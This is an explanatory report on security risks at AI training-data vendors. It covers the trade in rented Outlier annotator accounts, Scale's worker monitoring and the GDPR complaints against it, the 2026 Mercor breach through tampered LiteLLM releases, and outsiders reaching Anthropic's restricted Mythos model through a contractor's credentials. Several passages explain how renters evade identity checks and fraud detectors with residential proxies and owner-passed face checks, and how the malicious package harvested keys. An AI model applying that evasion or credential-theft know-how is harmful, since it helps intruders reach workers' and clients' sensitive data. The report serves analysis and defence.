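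The number of groups is a poor guide to the number of working accounts, because some sellers have no account to sell. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters joined the trade under false names, posing both as a buyer and as the owner of a European account. They saw people trading accounts for Outlier, CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific, with Outlier coming up most often.

### Why people want someone else's account

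Outlier hires around the world and bases pay on what is customary in each country. AFP (2025) reports that most data workers live in low-wage countries, while those in America and Europe usually earn much more. One seller told AlgorithmWatch that his account paid $35 an hour. If the owner of such an account let someone else do the work for 40% of the pay, the worker would earn $14 an hour, more than seven times the Brazilian average that Dias gives, and the owner would earn $21 an hour without doing any of the work. One Kenyan worker said the owner of a Canadian account let him keep half the pay.

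Other people can't get their own account. When Scale cut off its Kenyan workers in 2024, many experienced annotators had no permitted way to continue. AlgorithmWatch's reporters advertised for someone to work on an Outlier account and spoke to six candidates, all Kenyan.

Automated sign-up makes it easy to buy and sell worker accounts. An applicant gives a name, address and phone number, confirms the number through a link, provides identity and tax details, and sets up payment, usually through PayPal. No recruiter has to meet the applicant, so one person can fill in the form while another supplies the documents.

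Other gig workers also use accounts that aren't their own. Fortune's *Black-market groups on Facebook are reportedly selling Uber and DoorDash accounts* (2025) describes a trade that lets drivers avoid background checks. Some couriers lend their accounts free to friends who aren't legally allowed to work, and families sometimes share one account. But a courier on a borrowed account sees only a few customers' addresses, while an annotator may read thousands of strangers' conversations.

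### Sham sales and working accounts

AlgorithmWatch's only purchase was a scam. A reporter calling himself Bartolome paid $70 for an Outlier account and another $30 for a "fraud extension" that the seller said he needed. The seller then asked for $50 more and never gave him the password.

Buyers still have a reason to take the risk. At $35 an hour, a buyer would earn back the $100 price of a real account in about three hours. Even if nine sellers in ten were frauds, a buyer would spend about $1,000 to get one real account, and could earn that back in 29 hours of work if Outlier didn't close the account first.

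Another contact, "Felix", wanted to use Bartolome's identity to open a new account. Felix had a Kenyan phone number, but he applied through a Spanish residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home. Residential proxies are much harder for platforms to detect than the many VPNs whose addresses are well known. Outlier sent a text message to Bartolome's Spanish phone and asked for his photo ID, and the reporter stopped there. Felix claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day for work, though he had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

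Lending an identity is risky too. Someone else's earnings may appear under the lender's tax number, and the lender can't control where the documents go next. Another member of the WhatsApp group invited Bartolome to join a credit card fraud against a Spanish hypermarket chain.

The best evidence that these accounts work comes from people looking for an account owner to work for. Jonathan, a Kenyan mathematician, sent the reporters images with dates, project names and the internet address of the Italian proxy he used. Another man, Victor, showed them a Canadian account. A third, Mugo, said he managed a team and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. All three had a reason to exaggerate their experience, and images are easy to fake, but none of the men asked for money in advance.

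Scale has also struggled for years with duplicate accounts and VPN misuse, according to internal documents cited by Business Insider. Some annotators therefore very likely work on other people's accounts, but neither investigation measured how many.

### What a rented account gets around

The identity check is the first control to fail when someone buys an account. The original owner passes it with a real passport and a matching face, but the buyer reads the conversations. A background check fails for the same reason, since it covers only the original owner.

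The confidentiality agreement also binds the account's owner rather than the tenant. The vendor could sue the owner for a leak, but the owner may know the tenant only by a first name and a WhatsApp number. Access logs would record the tenant's activity under the owner's name, so the vendor could spend weeks investigating someone who had never opened the leaked file.

Location limits fail if the vendor relies on the account owner's address and the computer's apparent location. A vendor could check every document correctly and still have someone working on OpenAI's material from a country that OpenAI's rules exclude.

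Bans fail because they apply to accounts rather than people. A worker whom Outlier removes for spam can rent another account with a good record and start again. Buying or renting accounts also lets one person control many of them and answer the same question several times, when the answers are supposed to be independent.

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether the trade in worker accounts could give malicious actors access to sensitive material. Outlier didn't answer directly. It said that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting work, and that it uses "real-time behavioral signals" and other tools to detect fraud.

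AlgorithmWatch suspects that some sellers and workers belong to criminal networks. The invitation to commit card fraud supports this for one member of the group, but a person in Nairobi who rents an account to do maths problems may just want the pay. AlgorithmWatch doesn't document any account user who worked for a government or was under sanctions.

In July 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get remote IT jobs at more than 300 American companies under other people's identities. She kept the companies' laptops at her home so that the workers seemed to be in the US. A residential proxy and a borrowed passport would hide a worker's location and identity in much the same way on an annotation platform, so the method is plausible there. The case isn't evidence that anyone has used it there for espionage or to avoid sanctions.

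### Stronger checks at Outlier

Outlier has tightened its rules. In its July 2024 privacy policy, it said it might ask for proof of identity "in certain instances" and described identity verification as opt-in. Scale said in its September 2025 policy for its contributor platforms that it might collect selfies, identity documents and recordings at sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter". An American student in Germany who works for Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that the company had begun banning many more people and was investigating the Facebook groups.

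Scale also monitors some workers' screens. Workers told the Guardian they felt constantly watched through Hubstaff, a program that could take screenshots of the websites they visited. A source at Scale said the company used Hubstaff to pay people accurately and not to "actively monitor" them.

*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a notice about screen monitoring that Scale published in August 2026. On monitored projects, the tool takes a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes records video. Workers can refuse, but then they can't do paid sessions on those projects. Scale says refusing doesn't remove them from Outlier or stop them from working on other projects.

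### The complaints of October 2026

On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands, and each complaint is on behalf of one worker. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts the number of Outlier workers at more than 900,000.

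Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains why noyb filed complaints in four countries. A company with a main office in the EU usually deals with one lead regulator, but according to the complaints, Scale has no such office. The authorities in all four countries can therefore investigate separately, and they could reach different conclusions about the same tools.

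The first grievance in the complaints is that up to 19 trackers follow people while they work. A tracker is code on a web page that sends information about the visit to another company. Popular AI lists TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook among the companies with trackers on Outlier, and reports noyb's allegation that they receive internet addresses, identifiers and details of the page. One of noyb's lawyers asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?"

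A worker in the Netherlands recorded the connections that Outlier made on 22 May 2026 and found trackers from LinkedIn, Google, Fullstory and several others, as EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports. In the French complaint, noyb alleges that Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input and sent data every few seconds. Researchers found they could turn the resulting file into a video of the whole work session, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026).

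The second grievance concerns Persona, an American company that compares workers' faces with their identity documents. The complaints describe these checks as invasive and allege that Outlier repeated them without explanation, in breach of EU rules on biometric data. In *Wer dein Gesicht scannt, wenn du dich online verifizierst*, Vorkul (2026) also found that Persona's checks on users of other platforms go far beyond confirming identity.

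The third grievance is the easiest to test. According to the complaints that Bot Mutiny describes, Outlier never answered four workers who requested their own data between December 2025 and May 2026. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to respond, or three in complicated cases. Even the latest request was about five months old when noyb complained, so Scale has probably missed the deadline unless it can produce a dated reply or show a valid reason for refusing.

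### The research behind the complaints

Much of the evidence comes from DiPLab, a Paris-based group that studies digital work. DiPLab worked with Reversing.Works, a collective of security researchers, and Intérêt à Agir, a French association that brings legal cases. Nag (2026), in *KI-selskap samler inn arbeidernes persondata*, dates the researchers' report to 15 October and says interviewees often had to share biometric data.

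According to a summary written by ChatGPT (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*), the researchers interviewed about 35 workers in 13 European countries, examined internet traffic from 11 workers and read 94 annotation manuals. The traffic can be strong evidence that certain trackers ran in those 11 workers' browsers, but it can't establish how many of Outlier's other workers had the same trackers, especially if the trackers differed by country or date.

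The traffic also leaves legal questions open. A recording of a browser's connections may not show whether the worker had accepted optional cookies or what the receiving company did with the data. Hetzscholdt notes that Outlier's cookie policy gives users a choice about targeting and analytical cookies. To settle these questions, regulators would need Scale's records of each worker's choices and of how it set up the trackers.

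Scale rejected the allegations on 28 October as "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and that they require workers' consent. The company said it uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people correctly. It described the screen recorder as a separate tool that workers opt into and start themselves. It also said it doesn't sell workers' personal data or use it to train customers' models.

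The appeal to consent fits poorly with Scale's own notice on screen monitoring, in which Scale cites its legitimate interests, rather than consent, as its legal basis under the GDPR. Accepting the browser's request to share the screen lets the tool record, but Scale doesn't treat that click as legal consent. Relying on legitimate interests may well be the safer legal argument, because a worker who must accept monitoring to get paid has little freedom to refuse.

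Scale's 2025 policy also gives legitimate interests as the reason for verifying identity, but face checks are harder to justify on that basis. Under the GDPR, a company that uses biometric data to identify someone needs a further exception, such as explicit consent. Scale says workers may have another way to verify their identity "under certain circumstances". Consent to a face scan would be much more credible if workers could easily find that option and didn't lose tasks by choosing it.

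By 3 November, regulators had not established any wrongdoing, according to Popular AI. The complaints mix several kinds of monitoring, which a regulator could judge differently:

| Tool | What it collects | Evidence that Outlier uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona's identity checks | Identity documents, selfies, video and facial measurements | Scale's privacy policy |
| Screen monitoring | An image about once a minute, sometimes video | Scale's notice, described by Popular AI |
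| Session recording through Fullstory | Cursor movements and keyboard input, according to noyb | The French complaint, reported by EconoTimes |
| Advertising trackers | Internet addresses, identifiers and page details, according to noyb | Workers' browser traffic; Scale's policy also describes sharing data with advertising networks |

### More sensitive data to protect

These checks create new stores of data that someone could steal. Scale says it keeps verification data for up to two years after a worker's last interaction with its services, unless the law requires otherwise. A person who works on one two-week project and never returns could therefore have their facial measurements on file for another two years. Workers can't replace their facial measurements after a theft as they would a password, and the 2026 breach at Mercor made the theft of worker data a practical concern for the whole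 industry.

Persona's *Controller Privacy Policy* says the company deletes facial geometry once a check is complete, but that policy applies when Persona itself decides how to use the data. When Persona works for a client, its *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026) refers people to the client's own privacy information. Scale describes Persona as a service provider, so workers probably shouldn't rely on the promise of immediate deletion.

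Screen images are a risk to clients and their users as well as to workers. Scale acknowledges that they can include other tabs, notifications and information about third parties. They normally also show the task itself. If an annotator is reading a user's conversation about an illness, the monitoring tool may copy that conversation into a second system with its own permissions and deletion schedule. Redaction in the labelling tool helps only if it happens before the text appears on screen.

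At one image a minute, an eight-hour day produces 480 images. Scale says it deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, so it could hold 2,400 at a time from each person who works five full days a week, or 2.4 million from a project with 1,000 such people. Even with this fairly short retention period, someone who broke into the system would find a week of confidential work from every monitored project. Scale can keep video for 90 days.

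A session recording that includes the text on the page can create a similar copy at an outside company. Session recording software can usually mask parts of a page, but it is unclear from published accounts of the complaints whether Scale masked the tasks. Advertising trackers are harder to defend on security grounds, since Scale shares data with advertising networks for marketing, according to its policy. Removing those trackers from work pages would protect annotators' privacy and do little harm to fraud detection.

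### Telling a tenant from an owner

Face checks work best against accounts that people have bought outright or opened with stolen documents, because the person whose face is on file isn't available to pass the next check. Owners who rent out their accounts get a share of every payment, so they have a reason to help. They can pass the check themselves and then let the renter go back to work. More frequent checks make this less convenient, especially when the owner and renter are in different time zones, but they also interrupt every honest worker.

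The platform could look for changes in how someone types or moves the mouse, which might reveal a tenant who takes over an account after its owner has used it for months. This check wouldn't help with an account like the one Felix tried to open, where the tenant could do all the work from the first day. The platform would learn the tenant's habits and treat them as the owner's.

Screen images don't show who is at the keyboard, and Scale says its monitoring tool can't use the webcam. The images might expose a careless renter whose clock shows Nairobi time on an Italian account, or who leaves a chat with the account's owner open. But someone who earns a living this way would soon learn to avoid these mistakes.

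The monitoring is probably better at finding large operations. Forty accounts that share a device, a payment address or unusual working hours are much easier to spot than one account rented by its owner to a single tenant. Mugo said he didn't know why Outlier kept blocking his accounts, but he was sure that his proxy wasn't the problem. If he was right, Outlier had found some other sign that the accounts were connected.

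False alarms also harm honest workers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts are rented out, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 2% of honest workers. It would flag 80 rented accounts and 198 honest workers, who would make up about 71% of those flagged. Scale says in its notice that automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image. One Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that the company suspended their account for an unspecified breach of policy, never paid the $20 to $30 they had earned, and gave no proper response when they asked about it. Whatever the reason for that suspension, companies that use stricter detectors need a person who can hear appeals.

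For the most sensitive projects, a vendor could require a live face check at an unpredictable moment and give the worker only a minute to respond. It could keep the result and delete the images. The account's original owner could still stay on call and pass the check for whoever is using the account. A client that needs to know who is reading its data would therefore have to pay for a secured office, which most work doesn't justify.

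Vendors can also reduce the demand for other people's accounts. If Outlier paid the same rate for the same task everywhere, an Italian account would be worth much less to someone in Nairobi. If it reopened to Kenyans, some of the people now using proxies could apply under their own names. Equal pay would cost Outlier more or mean lower pay in Europe, and neither change would stop spammers who want to escape a ban. Some projects also have good reasons to hire in one country, such as needing speakers of a local dialect.

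Bonuses may encourage account sharing too. Bot Mutiny reports that DiPLab researcher Thomas Le Bonniec said workers had described bonuses of $100 to $200 for finishing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who worked 16 of those hours would have less than five minutes for each task. Two people taking turns on one account could reach the target much more easily.

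## The breach at Mercor, 2026

Because vendors check workers' identities and monitor their work, they hold identity documents, interview recordings and images of workers' screens. In late March 2026, an intruder got into Mercor's systems and downloaded personal data about some of its workers. The breach began with free software that thousands of other companies also used, and it may have exposed the training projects of several competing AI developers.

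### How tampered software reached Mercor

LiteLLM is an open-source library that programmers build into their software to give it a single way to send requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Programmers usually get it from PyPI, the main public repository of Python code, and the security firm Snyk says people typically download it millions of times a day (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Software that uses several AI services needs a key for each, so a computer running LiteLLM is a good place to steal credentials.

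According to BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise*, a group called TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a program that scans code for security flaws. This gave the group the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, and it used the token to upload two malicious versions. The added code searched for cloud credentials, keys to AI services and cryptocurrency wallets. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack because the attacker tampers with something the victim installs instead of attacking the victim directly.

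A company can install a malicious version without anyone choosing to. If a project requires LiteLLM but doesn't specify a version, the company's build system may fetch the newest one whenever it rebuilds the software. The malicious code then runs with the project's permissions and can read any credentials available to the project.

The tampered versions were removed from PyPI within hours of their discovery, but removing them didn't cancel the credentials they had already collected. Mercor says in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that the malware let the intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March. Those dates conflict with ComplianceHub's account, which places the LiteLLM attack on 27 March. Mercor also describes LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool", which fits Trivy much better.

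A rule against installing any release less than three days old would probably have kept the malicious versions out. It would also delay genuine security fixes, so a company would need to allow exceptions. Vetting by clients was less likely to help, because the questionnaires that developers send to vendors ask about subcontractors, and a company can use a free library without signing a contract.

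### Confirmation, claims and findings

By 1 April, Mercor had confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" hit through LiteLLM. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) counted this as the first confirmed disclosure by a victim. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) later reported that the attack had exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, the automated systems that build and test code. Those figures come from an AI-generated summary, but they are consistent with Mercor's reference to "thousands of companies".

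Lapsus$, an extortion gang known for tricking people into giving up their logins, claimed on its website that it had Mercor's data. It posted samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Reports differ widely on how much data the gang claimed to have. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, puts the claim at hundreds of gigabytes, while Nolan puts it at up to four terabytes, including source code and database records. Mercor declined at the time to say whether Lapsus$ was involved or whether anyone had taken data, according to TechInformed.

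GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* says the evidence points to TeamPCP despite the claims made under the Lapsus$ name. But both groups could have taken part. Researchers at the security firm Wiz said TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$, and TeamPCP had announced that it wanted extortion groups as partners. One group could have stolen the credentials and the other used them, so strong evidence about who tampered with LiteLLM doesn't settle who downloaded Mercor's files. Lapsus$ also had a reason to exaggerate the size of the theft, since Mercor would be more likely to pay if it believed more had been stolen.

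On 25 June, Mercor (2026) published the results of an investigation involving Google's security company Mandiant. The company said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, that the impact on clients' information was also very limited, and that the intruder had taken no employee data. It did not say how many people were affected. It also said it had found no evidence that anyone had used the data for fraud.

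ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* describes the source of the best-known figure, a complaint filed on 1 April by Lisa Gill of Hawaii, who alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people. She filed it almost three months before Mercor announced its findings, so the figure is only an allegation. It is still compatible with Mercor's wording, because 40,000 is 0.8% of the five million people who have signed up. Only about 30,000 professionals work on Mercor in a given week, so even a very small share of those who have signed up could outnumber its entire active workforce.

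Mercor emailed workers about the incident in early April but only told them on 25 and 26 June, about twelve weeks after the theft, whether the intruder had taken their data. It said reviewing the files accurately took time, and offered those affected two years of free credit monitoring.

### Three kinds of exposed material

Workers' identity records, images of their screens and clients' project files carry different risks, and the evidence of theft is much stronger for some than for others. Several allegations about workers' data come from lawsuits that Bindley (2026) described in the Wall Street Journal.

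| Material | What Mercor has confirmed | What the attackers claimed or posted | What plaintiffs or reporters say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and interview records | The intruder downloaded some workers' personal information | Two videos, apparently of contractors talking to Mercor's AI | Plaintiffs allege the breach exposed recorded interviews and facial biometric data |
| Images of workers' screens | Nothing specific in its June update | None among the samples Nolan describes | Plaintiffs allege the breach exposed them |
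| Clients' project files | A "very limited" impact on clients' information | Apparent Slack messages and support tickets | Unconfirmed reports of exposed datasets and details of secret projects |

A contractor may have given Mercor a government ID, a W-9 tax form and a recorded video interview, according to the law firm ClaimsHero. A W-9 normally includes the person's Social Security number. Together, these records could help a thief open a credit card. The interview also shows the person's face from several angles and captures their voice, so someone who also had the ID might be able to fake an identity check or open a worker account in the victim's name. Credit monitoring can alert people to new loans, but it won't detect this kind of impersonation. Mercor told each person which data the intruder took, but that part is blank in the copy of its notice on the Massachusetts government's website.

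The screen images are harder to assess. David Bevvino-Berv, a Mercor contractor who used to work at Goldman Sachs, alleges that Mercor required him to use monitoring software called Insightful. The software recorded his use of his bank account, health-insurance sites and around 240 other applications, according to extracts from Bindley's article published by Law in Action. He says nobody clearly told him it would capture anything beyond his work for Mercor.

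A company can search a database for Social Security numbers, but to find private information in screenshots it must view them or run text recognition. If the intruder took many such images, Mercor would have had to search extensively to find out whose details they showed. Some of those details would belong to clients or to people the contractor had emailed, who had never signed up with Mercor.

Mercor gives a plausible reason why its clients lost little. Many of them run projects on their own platforms, so the prompts and finished answers may never reach Mercor's systems. But annotators use Slack to ask what a rule means or why a reviewer rejected an answer, and managers reply with explanations. If the Slack messages Lapsus$ posted were genuine, separate platforms may have protected the finished data much better than the conversations about it. The security company Halborn says the stolen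 data also included Anthropic's naming conventions, which outsiders later used to reach an unreleased model.

### What grading criteria give away

None of the reports on Mercor suggest that anyone took model weights, which the security sections of the developers' frontier safety frameworks mainly aim to protect. The instructions and criteria that annotators use are also valuable, because they can help a competitor repeat part of the training.

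Suppose a developer wants its model to review leases better. A lawyer writes a task and a list of criteria. An answer earns 6 points for pointing out that the tenant can't leave early and 3 for including a question about when the tenant signed, and loses 5 for citing a law that doesn't apply. During training, a second model scores the first model's answers against the list. An answer that points out the restriction but cites the wrong law gets 1 point, while one that points out the restriction and includes the question gets 9, so training favours answers like the second.

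Anyone who has the task and the list can run much the same exercise on another model. The list also suggests what worries the developer, since a 5-point penalty for citing the wrong law makes little sense unless the current model does that fairly often. Thousands of such lists would show which professions the developer is working on, how it weighs caution against completeness, and where its model is weak.

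The tasks are also expensive to write. If each of 5,000 tasks takes an expert three hours at Mercor's average rate of $105 an hour, the experts earn about $1.6 million. Contractors receive 60 to 70% of what Mercor bills, so the client would pay around $2.4 million for material that a thief gets for nothing. If some of the tasks are meant for testing models rather than training them, a competitor could train on the stolen tests, and the developer would have to replace them to keep its comparisons fair.

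The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes training methods as perhaps the industry's "most closely guarded secrets", which is probably too strong for a single batch of tasks. The lists don't reveal how much computing power a developer used or how it combined this training with the rest, and researchers have already published the general method of training on criteria. Lists aimed at one model's weaknesses may also be of little use once a newer model no longer has them. A complete set from a current project would be much more valuable, especially with messages explaining why managers changed it.

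### How clients responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor in early April. Benzinga, citing WIRED, reported that the pause was indefinite and that other developers were also reconsidering their work with Mercor. A Meta spokesman later confirmed the pause to Bindley and said the company was investigating.

Meta's pause in its work with Mercor probably became permanent. In July, *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* (Outlook Business) still described an indefinite suspension, while the headline of *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) said the breach had cost Mercor its business with Meta. *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* (teiss), written after Mercor published its findings, reports that Meta had ended the work as part of a security review.

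This is hard to reconcile with Mercor's statement of 25 June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us". Mercor may not count Meta as a frontier lab, or may have meant only the labs that were still its clients. Meta could leave more easily than most because it owns 49% of Scale AI, one of Mercor's competitors.

OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated. It told WIRED that the breach did not affect its users' data, but it was still checking whether the intruder had reached its proprietary training data, so it remained unclear what a competitor might have learned. Anthropic declined to comment to Bindley, although GRC Report says it was also reviewing its exposure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all still Mercor clients in July.

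Mercor's business grew quickly despite the breach. Its annualised revenue doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the four months before July. In November, it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Those figures alone could lead other vendors to underestimate the cost of a serious breach. Mercor might have grown even faster without it, and a smaller vendor that lost a client like Meta could have gone out of business.

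The pause was harder on contractors. Mercor pays them by the hour, so they lose that income when a client stops a project. Someone who worked 20 hours a week at $105 an hour would lose $2,100 a week. By July, Mercor was paying contractors more than $4 million a day. If one client's projects made up 5% of that, stopping them would cost contractors about $200,000 a day. An indefinite pause also leaves people unsure whether to wait or look for other work. Mercor's growth probably helped some of them find new projects, but a specialist may have to wait for another client that needs the same expertise.

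### The lawsuits

Gill's complaint was one of several that contractors filed against Mercor on 1 April. HR Dive counted at least four proposed class actions that month in the federal court for Northern California, and Bindley counted at least seven in all by 22 April. ComplianceHub also lists a suit in Texas that names BerriAI, the start-up that maintains LiteLLM, and Delve, a compliance firm.

The first suits mostly concern Mercor's security. The plaintiffs say it failed to take basic precautions, which left them open to identity theft. Later claims also cover how Mercor collected and used the data. In a suit filed on 21 April, the plaintiffs allege that Mercor shared background checks with partners in violation of federal rules. They also allege that it gave clients data collected by monitoring contractors' computers and used recorded job interviews to train AI. The alleged practices could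 be unlawful even without the breach.

Mercor told Bindley that it strongly disputes "the speculative claims in these lawsuits" and says it complies with the law. In its June findings, Mercor admitted that an intruder had downloaded personal data, so the plaintiffs no longer have to prove this. Mercor also said it had found no sign of fraud, which helps its defence because US federal courts require people who sue for damages to show a concrete harm. Judges have disagreed about whether a risk of future identity theft is enough.

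Arbitration could prevent a large class action. ClaimsHero says Mercor's agreement with its workers requires disputes to go to JAMS, a private arbitration company. If judges enforce that term, each contractor may have to bring a separate claim, which is rarely worthwhile for a loss of a few hundred dollars. ClaimsHero is recruiting clients for such claims, so it has an interest in presenting arbitration as the best option. By early December 2026, no court appeared to have decided whether Mercor was liable, and there was no sign of a settlement.

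### Work done for earlier employers

Developers pay experts partly for what they learned in previous jobs. A former banker can legitimately teach a model how to value a company, but normally has no right to upload a spreadsheet that belongs to the bank. The plaintiffs in the suit filed on 21 April allege that Mercor trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Bevvino-Berv says he came across prompts and financial models that he suspected fellow workers had drawn from other companies' confidential material.

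His background makes him well placed to recognise a real bank's work. But clients pay experts to produce realistic material, so a good imitation could look much the same. His account, as reported, also doesn't establish that Mercor asked anyone for old employers' files. A project could encourage people to share them even if nobody asked. If the fee per task is fixed, a contractor who can either build a financial model from scratch in six hours or change the names in an old one in twenty minutes has a strong reason to reuse the old one.

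Such a file would add another company's secrets to the vendor's systems. The former employer would have no contract with Mercor and wouldn't know to ask it to delete the file. Mercor would be unlikely to warn the employer after a breach, because it might not know whose file it was. There is no public evidence that the intruder took such files. A vendor could reduce the risk by making contractors start from its own blank template and by checking uploads for hidden details that office software often saves, such as the author's company.

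Scale AI, a competitor, sued Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a Scale manager downloaded more than 100 documents about customer strategy and other confidential matters to a personal Google Drive while in contact with Mercor. Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025) says the manager allegedly met Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, while still working at Scale. If the allegation is true, plans that clients had shared with Scale could have reached Mercor without any hacking.

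### One vendor for several rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are competitors, but all three buy from Mercor, as Meta did before the breach. An intruder who wanted material from all four would normally have to break into four well-defended companies, but at a vendor they share, one set of stolen credentials might be enough. The intruder could also compare the developers' projects and see, for example, that three developers had started paying for tax work in the same month.

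Sharing a vendor doesn't necessarily mean more breaches. Suppose each vendor has an independent 5% chance of a serious breach each year. If five developers share one vendor, there is a 5% chance that all five lose material together. If each has its own vendor, the chance that at least one loses material rises to about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), but all five are extremely unlikely to lose it in the same year. A large vendor can also afford better security than a small one, although it is a more attractive target.

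If each vendor independently has a 5% chance of a breach each year, a developer that splits its work among 12 vendors has about a 46% chance each year that at least one is breached (1 − 0.95¹²). Each breach would expose only part of the developer's work, so splitting it makes sense if the main worry is losing an entire training plan. It makes less sense for users' conversations, because they could leak from any company that holds them.

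These calculations assume that breaches are independent, but many vendors use the same software. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) treats the case as a warning for AI vendors that depend on open-source code. A developer that left Mercor for a competitor could easily have found that the new vendor used LiteLLM too. In a similar but larger case in 2023, the Cl0p gang breached hundreds of organisations through a flaw in MOVEit, a popular file-transfer program. The attacks affected nearly 100 million people.

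Vendors also have commercial reasons to reuse what they build. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) says Mercor serves AI developers and its other business customers with the same expert network, evaluation methods and training infrastructure, and that what it learns from one group helps it serve the other. A vendor can reuse a good interview process without revealing anything about a client, and Foody doesn't describe sharing confidential files. But if the shared infrastructure includes storage or login systems, a single break-in could reach more than one client's work.

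Keeping projects on the client's own platform reduces this danger, as Mercor says it did in March. For material it has to hold, a vendor can give each client separate storage and credentials, so that a key stolen from one project doesn't open another. It can also delete instructions and messages when a project ends. Mercor's list of improvements since the breach includes checking all the outside software it uses, replacing credentials regularly and having specialists watch for intrusions around the clock. The list doesn't include separating clients from one another, though Mercor may already have done that.

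A developer can also ask each vendor for a software bill of materials, a list of the libraries its systems use. Comparing the lists would show which vendors a single tampered library could affect. With them, the developer would also have known which vendors to call on the first day of the LiteLLM attack.

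## Vendor credentials misused to reach other systems, 2026

An intruder in a vendor's systems can take the files stored there, as happened at Mercor, or use the vendor's access to reach its clients' systems. In April 2026, a contractor's access helped outsiders use a model that Anthropic had kept from general release. In October, someone misused the internal credentials of Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Three of its customers, Uber, Cursor and Notion, later had to warn people about exposed data.

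### Outsiders using Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company offered it to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations for defensive security work. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group from a private Discord channel gained access on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg first reported the access on 21 April, after the group showed it screenshots and a live demonstration.

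One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group reportedly used that person's credentials, along with details from the Mercor breach that helped it locate the model. Hiding a model's location is weak protection because anyone who learns or guesses it can try to get in, so the system should also check whether each account has permission to use that model. Press reports do not make clear whether the contractor had permission to use Mythos or the vendor's environment failed to check.

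Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, dates the access to February, which is almost certainly a mistake. She agrees that the group got in on the day of the model's debut, which was 7 April. The intruder at Mercor didn't get in until 24 March, so nobody could have used details from that breach in February.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. The live demonstration is strong evidence that the group could use the model, but the evidence about what the group did with it is weaker. Bloomberg's source said the group used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity, reportedly to avoid detection. The source also said the group could use other unreleased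 Anthropic models. Someone close to the group would have a reason to make it look harmless, and confirming the account would require logs from Anthropic or the vendor.

The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the results of its investigation since then.

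David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. If 5,000 people had access and each independently had a one-in-5,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. The Discord group's success is evidence of weak controls at one vendor, but it doesn't support Lindner's further claim that China must already have got in.

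### The break-in at Fireworks AI

Fireworks mainly runs open AI models for other companies, and it also offers tools for training and testing models. It is not an annotation vendor, but the case is relevant to human feedback work because customers had given Fireworks much the same things that annotation vendors receive: users' chats, records that could be used for training, and keys to clients' storage. Other companies that help test models also hold keys. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* describes a break-in at one that stored its customers' keys to AI providers.

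On 6 October 2026, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the intruder had read the settings of some customers' evaluation jobs, including keys and tokens those customers had stored. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets.

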